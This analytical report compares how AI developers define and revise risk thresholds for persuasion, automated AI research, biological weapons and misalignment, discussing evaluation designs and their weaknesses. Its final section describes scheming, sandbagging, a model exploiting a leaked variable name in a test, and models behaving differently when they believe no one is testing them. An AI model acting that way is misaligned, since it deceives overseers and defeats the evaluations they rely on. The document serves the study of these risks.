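| Critical | Persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets |

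Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or lower after safeguards. It could not continue developing a model that scored Critical even with safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI would instead handle it through the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. The announcement lists the five criteria for tracking a risk but doesn't explain which of them persuasion fails. Measurability seems the most likely, since OpenAI later called its approach to manipulation exploratory and argued for monitoring after release.

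In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and is less clearly defined and less clearly harmful than weapons or hacking. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that was very good at this would have looked dangerous on OpenAI's scale.

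The 2023 levels also support his point about measurement. Testers can show readers a model's article and a newspaper op-ed and compare the effects. It is much harder to see how they could test whether a model is as persuasive as a country-wide change agent, the level at which OpenAI would have had to hold a model back.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. She may well be right, but she is mostly disagreeing with OpenAI's standard, which is based on deaths, grave injuries and dollars across society as a whole. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected for a different reason, calling the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of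 language models. If models are getting better at persuasion, that is at least a reason to keep measuring it.

Persuasion never fitted OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risk very well. In 2023 the company defined such risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people, and someone could swing an election without killing anybody or destroying any property. The financial figure was the same in 2025, so OpenAI didn't exclude persuasion by raising it. OpenAI's 2026 legal framework defines systemic risks as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" and lists harmful manipulation among them. The law prompted that list and the framework's threshold for severity is far lower, so this doesn't settle whether manipulation meets the catastrophic standard, though it does make it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

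The change had more effect on public information about OpenAI's models than on which models it could release. In the same update, OpenAI began to allow the release of High-capability models with sufficient safeguards, so a High rating for persuasion would not necessarily have stopped a release. But according to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI also said it would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. Without those assessments, readers of a system card have no score to check whether a new model is more persuasive than the last.

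OpenAI's other measures cover part of the gap. Investigators can find an organised influence campaign because it leaves patterns across many accounts, and the rules on campaigning restrain anyone who obeys them or fears getting caught. These measures do much less about a model that persuades individual users to act against their own interests, which was the Critical level in 2023. The user is then the victim, so there may be no misuse to detect. The Model Spec is supposed to prevent such behaviour, but it doesn't show whether models follow it.

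Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, although its threshold is still exploratory. OpenAI was probably right that nobody could write a good release threshold for persuasion, but its decision to stop testing is harder to defend. Tests at the lower levels were feasible, and OpenAI could have published the scores without setting a threshold.

### When the tests for automated research ran out

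The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's best guess that, of all the threats from AI, automated research is the most likely to transform the world. But Anthropic had difficulty measuring how close its models were to automating research.

At the time, a model met the threshold if it could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. On one internal suite of AI research tests, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. On another, made of scaled-down research projects, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, a cutoff that the suite's designer had chosen by judgement. Opus 4.6's score meant that Anthropic could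 no longer use this suite to rule that out, though it didn't prove that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher.

So Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought there was a greater than 50% chance that Opus 4.6, given better tooling, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe "very low".

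METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined this reasoning in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found that the judgement rested "primarily" on the survey, which had several problems. One was that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The reported result would have been the same whether all 16 privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%, though only 1% would support a claim of very low risk.

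Five of the 16 had at first given some other answer. Anthropic went back to them for clarification and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But the follow-up could turn a worrying answer into a reassuring one, while nobody checked whether any of the reassuring answers were mistaken. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

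The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was deciding whether to rule out, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's experiments on how AI affects software developers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge the effect of AI on their own work.

The most important problem was that Anthropic's threshold included dramatic acceleration, but its key question was only about replacing a junior researcher. METR pointed out that AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously without full automation.

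Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its own evidence didn't establish it. Switching from the test suite to the survey did change what Anthropic could claim, since the suite no longer ruled anything out by Anthropic's own threshold.

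### A new threshold for automated research

Later in 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling.

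If anything, the new wording looks stricter than the old. It replaces "dramatically" with a number, can be triggered by expected progress, and addresses METR's point about acceleration short of full automation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls it harder to parse "but fine".

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling each researcher's output. In Cotra's simple model, AI improves partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about 4 to 9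 times as fast.

The same model can be run in the other direction, starting from the February survey, in which the median estimate from Anthropic's staff was that AI had doubled their productivity. In the model, doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4 (√2) and overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.3. A change that small is hard to see in noisy data, and it is consistent with Anthropic's low-confidence estimate in February that progress had been fairly steady. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times.

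Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first to use the new threshold. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

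The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty, but it determined which side of the threshold Anthropic reported being on. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which they described as an early warning.

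METR published a broader investigation on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate had Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range runs from well below the threshold to far above it. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Cotra, who had no part in the investigation and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

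Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. The new threshold is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark, which anyone with access to the model can run, because only Anthropic has the data to calculate how fast its own research is going. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible reading.

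In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have defined this risk away by rewording the threshold. The new wording led it to make an uncomfortable public admission within a few months. The old wording might not have, because Anthropic could have argued for a long time about whether a doubling was "dramatic". The August report comes closer to defining the risk away. Anthropic left its doubts out of the public version, which let it say it was below the threshold, and for almost three months readers had nothing to correct that impression.

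### Novel biological weapons

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and here the change cut both ways.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help that counts | Any significant help | Substituting for scarce human expertise |
| Compared with | Not specified | What a team could do with the best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | At least as bad as COVID-19 |

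The new version covers a wider range of disasters, since an attack about as bad as COVID-19 now counts. It also gives assessors a fixed baseline. But it covers fewer ways of causing a disaster. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about "looking only at that path".

Anthropic had good reason to want a more specific threshold than "significant help", which doesn't settle how much weight to give different test results. In February, it acknowledged that this threat was "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations" and that it hadn't yet worked out which kinds of help mattered most. Its results conflicted. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a set of creative biology questions, while people with PhDs scored 0.14, though Anthropic considered this weak evidence. In a trial where experts drew up a difficult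 laboratory protocol, their work averaged 5.6 critical failures, more than the 1.8 Anthropic needed to rule out serious danger.

The objection is still strong, partly because of Anthropic's own evidence. Specialists who spent two days trying to use Opus 4.6 for this purpose generally agreed that it was a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, but found that it couldn't consistently produce original ideas. A model like that might significantly help a team that already has experts, without replacing any of them.

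Suppose a secret weapons programme can try 10 designs a year, each with a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 10%. If a model lets the same scientists try 100 designs a year, the chance rises to about 63%, even if every idea is theirs. One could argue that the scientists' time is a form of scarce expertise, and that a model doing ten times their routine work substitutes for it. Whether the new threshold covers this case depends on how Anthropic's assessors interpret it while a model is waiting for approval.

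Speeding up an expert team was a foreseeable path to harm, which could be just as severe as the harm from a model replacing an expert. It is doubtful that anything else covers this path. Anthropic uses classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests, but in February it aimed the strong ones at known weapons and had not extended them to everything that might help with new weapons. It was concerned that doing so would hold back useful research in the life sciences, and it wasn't sure that the benefits would outweigh that harm. The threshold does have a gap, but the charge isn't proven, because there is no evidence that the new wording changed a claim. In February, Anthropic judged that its models didn't meet the old threshold either, and no model is publicly known to have met the old wording but not the new one.

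### When it is fair to change the rules

Developers wrote their early thresholds with very little evidence. In 2023, OpenAI called its own levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but found it very vague in several places and thought its Critical thresholds seemed too high. Holding OpenAI to that text permanently would have preserved its errors along with its commitments. Mowshowitz has since made the related argument that a developer can't risk writing a strict rule if it can never loosen it.

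Testing also takes money and scarce experts, and skipping a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Anthropic doesn't run its costly trial of whether a model can help with biological weapons on its most capable models, because it already assumes they need stronger protections. It saves the trial for weaker models that might not need them.

Other risks are better handled outside a developer's own tests. Anthropic left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its February report because, it said, an attacker's main obstacle is getting the materials, whereas knowledge can do much more to speed up work on chemical and biological weapons. It also works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks, which is much better than leaving them to company staff who can't see classified information.

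All these reasons are more convincing when no model is close to a threshold. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be approaching them. Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event. He thinks companies should sometimes honour a threshold even if they now think it is wrong, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to disregard it.

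By this standard, the new wording on novel weapons deserves the most scrutiny. Anthropic narrowed the kinds of help that count toward the threshold when its models were already outscoring people with PhDs on some of the related tests. It could remove much of the doubt by also stating whether each of its next few models would have crossed the old threshold.

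## What biological-weapon tests assume

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all track biological weapons, but their tests differ, largely because the companies have different ideas of who the attacker is and what stands in that person's way. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan for a relative beginner who wants to make a known weapon and for experts who want something new. Anthropic assumes the beginner has a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model that explains routine laboratory work might help that person a great deal but be of little use to an expert.

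Testing is patchier outside the leading American companies. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. In a later comparison, the Future of Life Institute recorded results from xAI but none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

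### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What happens | Attacker it fits | Obstacle it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | The model picks answers to factual questions | Someone with little scientific knowledge | Finding information |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | The model works out why an experiment failed | A novice with no experienced colleague to ask | Practical know-how |
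| Agent task | The model does a long piece of work with software tools | Someone who can hand work over to the model | The amount of skilled work |
| Controlled trial | People attempt a task with or without the model | Whoever the researchers recruit | Whatever the recruits must do for themselves |

Knowledge tests are cheap, and anyone can compare the scores across companies and years. A common one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg think its questions often resemble a science quiz, possibly because its makers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Models had largely saturated it by mid-2025.

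Troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring the help a novice would need. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and asks which of several statements about it are true. Many answers depend on experience that nobody has written down. Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative than the knowledge tests. They are less impressed by ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols with artificial errors added, because a real attacker could look up the correct version.

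Anthropic and OpenAI both use SecureBio's virology questions, but they set different thresholds. Anthropic calls a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%. A model that scored 25% would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. This made no difference in September 2026, when Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 both scored above 55%.

An easier answer format can also hide progress between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI reported 59% on this test for both its o3 model and the older o1. OpenAI had asked for a single correct answer. When SecureBio used a harder format that required every correct statement and no incorrect ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

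In an agent task, the model does the work itself, so the attacker's own skill matters less. In Anthropic's two long virology tasks, the model designs a complex process from start to finish. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these tasks, against a mark of 0.80. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tasks such as writing code for a laboratory robot and designing proteins with specialised AI tools.

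Both companies also test whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments, on the theory that this would save an expert attacker much trial and error. OpenAI introduced three such tests with Astra, all using unpublished results from experiments that collaborators had run on relatively safe stand-ins. It based the pass marks partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and admits that such marks are hard to set. Astra missed the pass mark on all three tests and on an older one that OpenAI kept.

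In that older test, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble properly. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics developed it, and Anthropic uses a variant. OpenAI gives the model 5,000 labelled examples and requires a rank correlation of 0.600 between its predictions and the laboratory results. Astra scored 0.528 and failed. Anthropic gives no labelled examples and sets its pass mark at the performance of a freely available protein model. Mythos 5.1 beat that model and passed. In OpenAI's version, a simple baseline built on the same protein model scored 0.288, well below Astra. The set-ups are too different for a direct comparison, but the two companies clearly differ on what level of skill is worrying. OpenAI's mark is meant to indicate a dangerous capability, whereas Anthropic describes its test as an early indicator that is "necessary but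 insufficient" for the design of new sequences.

OpenAI also retired two prediction and design tests after finding flaws in them. In one, the model had to find working proteins among five candidates without being told that only one worked. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a variable name containing "single_true". In the other, AI models graded the designs, so OpenAI worried it would become hard to tell real biological skill from imitation of the graders' mistakes.

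### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had the models' safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions.

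Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This doesn't show that the models were useless, because with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

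Participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Tests done on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models averaged 27.7% on the virology test, above the experts' average, while novices without them averaged 5.1%. Across all the tests, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A developer would conclude from this trial alone that models make novices perform roughly as well as experts, but might conclude from the laboratory trial alone that they barely help.

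One explanation for the gap is that text can't teach the hand skills of laboratory work, in which case better models wouldn't close it quickly. But SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models frequently recommended incorrect materials for one of the hardest tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier and reports that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current models than about the ones it tested, and someone would have to repeat it to find out how much has changed.

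Trials that test only planning are easier to repeat. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial on virology protocols. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the strongest set-up, and participants averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. These differences are large, but Hong and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume they would carry over to the laboratory.

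Anthropic's September exercise with Mythos 5.1 looked at whether generalists using the model could do the work of scarce experts. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams had specialist knowledge of plant disease and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Because every team had the model, we can't tell how much of this was due to it, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

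### From a score to a risk

Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous. An invented example shows why. Suppose an attacker has to get through four stages, and that a novice's chances are 0.5 for planning, 0.1 for getting materials, 0.02 for laboratory work and 0.2 for everything after that. The chance of getting through all four is

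0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

If a model doesn't help in the laboratory, the third number stays at 0.02, so the total can't exceed 1 in 50 even if the model makes every other stage certain. The tester can work out this limit without knowing the other numbers. If the model instead raises the third number to 0.2, the total rises tenfold, to 1 in 500. Whether an attack is now likely depends on the other three stages, which the laboratory test didn't measure, and on how many people try.

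A low score is reassuring only if the attacker needs the skill and can't get it elsewhere. A model's failure on a troubleshooting test is therefore reassuring about novices, but it offers little reassurance about professional virologists, who already have the skill. The testers must also have got the model to do its best. For this reason, OpenAI counts refusals as successes on its High tests, and both companies run some tests on "helpful-only" versions of their models, trained not to refuse.

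Forecasters also expect risk to rise more slowly than laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. A simple model gives the same result if a quarter of the original risk grows in proportion to novices' skill and the rest stays the same (5 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 2).

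Both companies have dealt with the ambiguity at the lower threshold by assuming that their models have reached it. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and it says further laboratory studies may change this. Anthropic does much the same with its threshold for known weapons. Ho and Berg thought in 2025 that Anthropic was largely justified, and I see little reason to disagree now, because the safeguards burden legitimate researchers but waiting for proof could be much worse.

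Anthropic can't use the same approach for novel weapons unless it is willing to say that its models have crossed that threshold too. It has reworded the threshold to focus on replacing scarce experts. Mythos 5.1 passed the marks set in both of Anthropic's automated tests for this threat, so the case that it hasn't crossed the threshold depends on the judgment of people who worked with the model. Biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

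Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying: the model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresents published findings, and is badly calibrated on technical details. The lack of new ideas seems the strongest of these, because both expert and non-expert reviewers found it. The errors are less reassuring, because Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, and a well-funded team is likely to include such people. Testers mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version whose weaknesses may have been more pronounced, and Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

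The judgement has been close for some time. In June 2026, Anthropic said that whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, again found that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, citing several of the same weaknesses.

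### What result would change the conclusion?

Critics of the 2025 reports objected that developers published strong scores and concluded that their models weren't too dangerous, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. Unless a developer says which results would have changed its conclusion, readers can't tell whether the tests influenced that conclusion at all.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that Gemini beat them on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google DeepMind had concluded that the model was below even its early-warning level. That conclusion may have been right, but the published scores didn't support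 it.

Stating a threshold doesn't help if nobody can interpret it. For a trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, as Ho and Berg point out. This could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the scale.

Reed and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically. They used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, to compare the Gemini report with OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude 4, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the three authors judged each item independently, and the group then settled disagreements. Afterwards, they invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were only partly met. No report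 met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers got the best performance from the model, and stating what would falsify the conclusion.

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the industry as a whole was probably worse. However, the reports predate STREAM, a checklist that covers only benchmarks, not trials or expert red-teaming. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They ask only that companies publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk.

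Developers have since answered part of the objection by publishing more about their tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives a pass mark for every biological test and says how many Astra passed. Anthropic publishes marks for its automated tests, the scale its experts used, and the weaknesses that led it to judge its model below the threshold. A reader can infer that a model without those weaknesses would probably cross it.

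The tests still lack a rule for mixed results. OpenAI concluded that Astra wasn't Critical because it passed none of the four current tests, but it's unclear what one or two passes would have meant. Anthropic's models can pass the automated tests for novel weapons without crossing the threshold, so readers need to know what the experts would have to report for a model to cross it. A reporting standard could have developers explain this before testing starts, when they don't yet know which answer would suit them.

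### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests begin after the attacker has solved some difficult problems. Ho and Berg note that virologists consider well-equipped laboratories expensive and hard to acquire without being noticed. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, so their trial couldn't show whether a model helps anyone get them. Both companies report a SecureBio test related to acquisition, which measures whether a model can get around DNA suppliers' screening. But Anthropic plans to drop its version because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

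Cost is the main reason for these gaps. Safety is another, since a realistic test of acquisition would come uncomfortably close to actual acquisition. Ho and Berg think that requiring such tests regularly may be too high a standard. They also note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories, so the obstacle the tests leave out would not stop them.

An attacker also has to choose a plan, organise people and avoid attention. Benchmarks barely test these tasks, but Anthropic's expert reviewers described Mythos 5.1 as very strong at logistics and operational matters, so models may already help with at least one of them.

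Chemical weapons get much less attention than biological ones. The Future of Life Institute reported in late 2025 that Anthropic had not tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risks, while Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Anthropic has since added chemists to its red-teaming, but all its automated tests in this area are still biological, as are all eight of OpenAI's current ones. The greater damage that biological weapons could do and the difficulty of getting radiological materials are sensible reasons to test biology first, but they aren't evidence of how much a model would help a chemist.

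Ho and Berg also warned that focusing on language models misses specialised biological design tools, which might do more to increase the worst possible harm. Developers have started to address this by letting models use such tools during tests. SecureBio asked Astra to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

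The assumption about who the attackers are may be the least tested. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. Novices may be undercounted among the users Anthropic detected, since they may be harder to spot or may give up sooner. But trained scientists don't need to be taught basic laboratory skills, so neither the troubleshooting tests nor the novice trials measure how much a model helps them.

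The assumptions behind these tests also complicate decisions about access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which is the same underlying model. Vetting should keep out most novices, but it is harder to identify a qualified scientist at a real institution who intends to misuse the model. The relevant evidence for that case comes from expert red-teaming, in which a handful of reviewers disagreed about how much the model helped.

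## What misalignment tests assume

Every biological-weapon test assumes a human attacker, but in a misalignment test the possible attacker is the model itself. Unlike a virus, the model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

Four developers test for misalignment in different ways. Google tests whether a model has the skills it would need to get around its overseers. Anthropic runs its models through many scenarios and looks for bad tendencies. OpenAI stages situations in which a model could mislead a user or exceed its permissions, and counts how often it does. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, started with a public honesty benchmark and a pass mark, but has since dropped the pass mark.

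| Developer | What the tests look for | When a good result is reassuring | Pass mark now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Skill at evading oversight | If serious harm would take that skill, and the model isn't hiding it | A level described in words |
| Anthropic | Bad tendencies across many scenarios | If a dangerous tendency would show up in at least some of them | No single score; staff weigh the evidence |
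| OpenAI | Particular acts of deception or overstepping | If the model behaves the same way in ordinary work | No threshold in the Preparedness Framework; tiers in the Governance Framework |
| xAI | Deception and sycophancy, among other tendencies | If those tendencies track the risk of losing control | None published |

### Google: a model that can't scheme

Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Google's approach assumes that a model can't scheme successfully without situational awareness and stealth, the two abilities behind the misalignment threshold in version 3.1 of its framework. For example, a coding model that wanted to slip a flaw into a program would have to work out which changes people review and then make one they wouldn't notice. If the model can't do either of these things, its goals make little practical difference yet.

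A low score is more informative than a high one, as in a bottleneck test for biological weapons, because a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to. Google therefore treats the risk from a model as acceptable if it reaches none of the company's capability levels. The main advantage of this approach is that testers don't have to find out the model's goals, which nobody knows how to do reliably. They only have to get the model's best performance, and Google tries to give models suitable tools and enough computing power for that.

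One difficulty is sandbagging, in which a model fails a test on purpose. To do this, the model would need to recognise the test and hide its ability, which are roughly the skills that the test measures. A low score could therefore come from a model that lacks these skills or from one that is very good at them. Testers can partly guard against this by following a series of models, since the skills should appear gradually and a sudden fall in scores would be suspicious.

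The argument also stops working once a model becomes capable enough. Astra can sandbag undetected when testers tell it to, so at least one developer can no longer rely on its model being unable to do this. Google has planned for the same situation. It can still accept the risk of a model that reaches the stealth level if its safeguards are good enough or if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm would require. The second condition calls for evidence about how the model tends to behave, which the other three companies' tests are meant to provide.

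Some harm doesn't require stealth. A model could, for example, delete a hospital's records in full view because it misunderstood an instruction.

### Anthropic: many scenarios

In Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, one AI model simulates the users and tools that the model under test interacts with, and another scores the transcripts for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Nobody has to write each conversation by hand, so Anthropic can test far more situations than a team of people could.

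The theory is that a dangerous tendency will show itself somewhere if testers look in enough places. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of situations, the chance that an audit of *n* independent scenarios catches it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tendency that appears in 1 situation out of 100 has an over 99% chance of appearing at least once in 500 scenarios. If it appears in 1 situation out of 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.5%. An audit that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against common problems but weak evidence against rare ones. These figures also assume that the judge recognises the behaviour and that the scenarios resemble real use.

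Anthropic makes much the same distinction in its August 2026 risk report. It calls misalignment "pervasive" if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that one would expect to see it in training or testing, and "context-dependent" if it occurs in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the context could simply be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model might misbehave in a large share of its real work but never during the audit. In the formula, *p* would be zero for every scenario the model recognised as a test, so running more of these scenarios wouldn't help.

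### OpenAI: particular acts

OpenAI's tests of deception and unauthorised action are narrower and easier to interpret. In the broken-search test, a model that hides the problem has misled the user, regardless of what it was trying to do. A developer can also repeat the same test with each new model, as OpenAI did with Astra and its predecessor.

Each test covers little beyond its own situation, and test designers can only stage acts they have thought of. A model might report a broken tool honestly because its training included many broken tools, yet still conceal that it had edited a file it wasn't supposed to touch.

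OpenAI's Governance Framework defines loss of control more broadly, borrowing partly from criminal law. That part of the definition may depend on intent as well as on what the model does, because theft generally requires intent, so someone who takes the wrong coat by mistake isn't a thief. The wording sounds purely behavioral, which would suit OpenAI's style of testing, and it is unclear how OpenAI would apply it to a model that moved money to the wrong account through a misunderstanding.

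### How the MASK benchmark works

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. The two differ when a model is honestly mistaken, or when it knows the truth and lies. The paper argues that many so-called honesty benchmarks measure whether a model's beliefs are correct.

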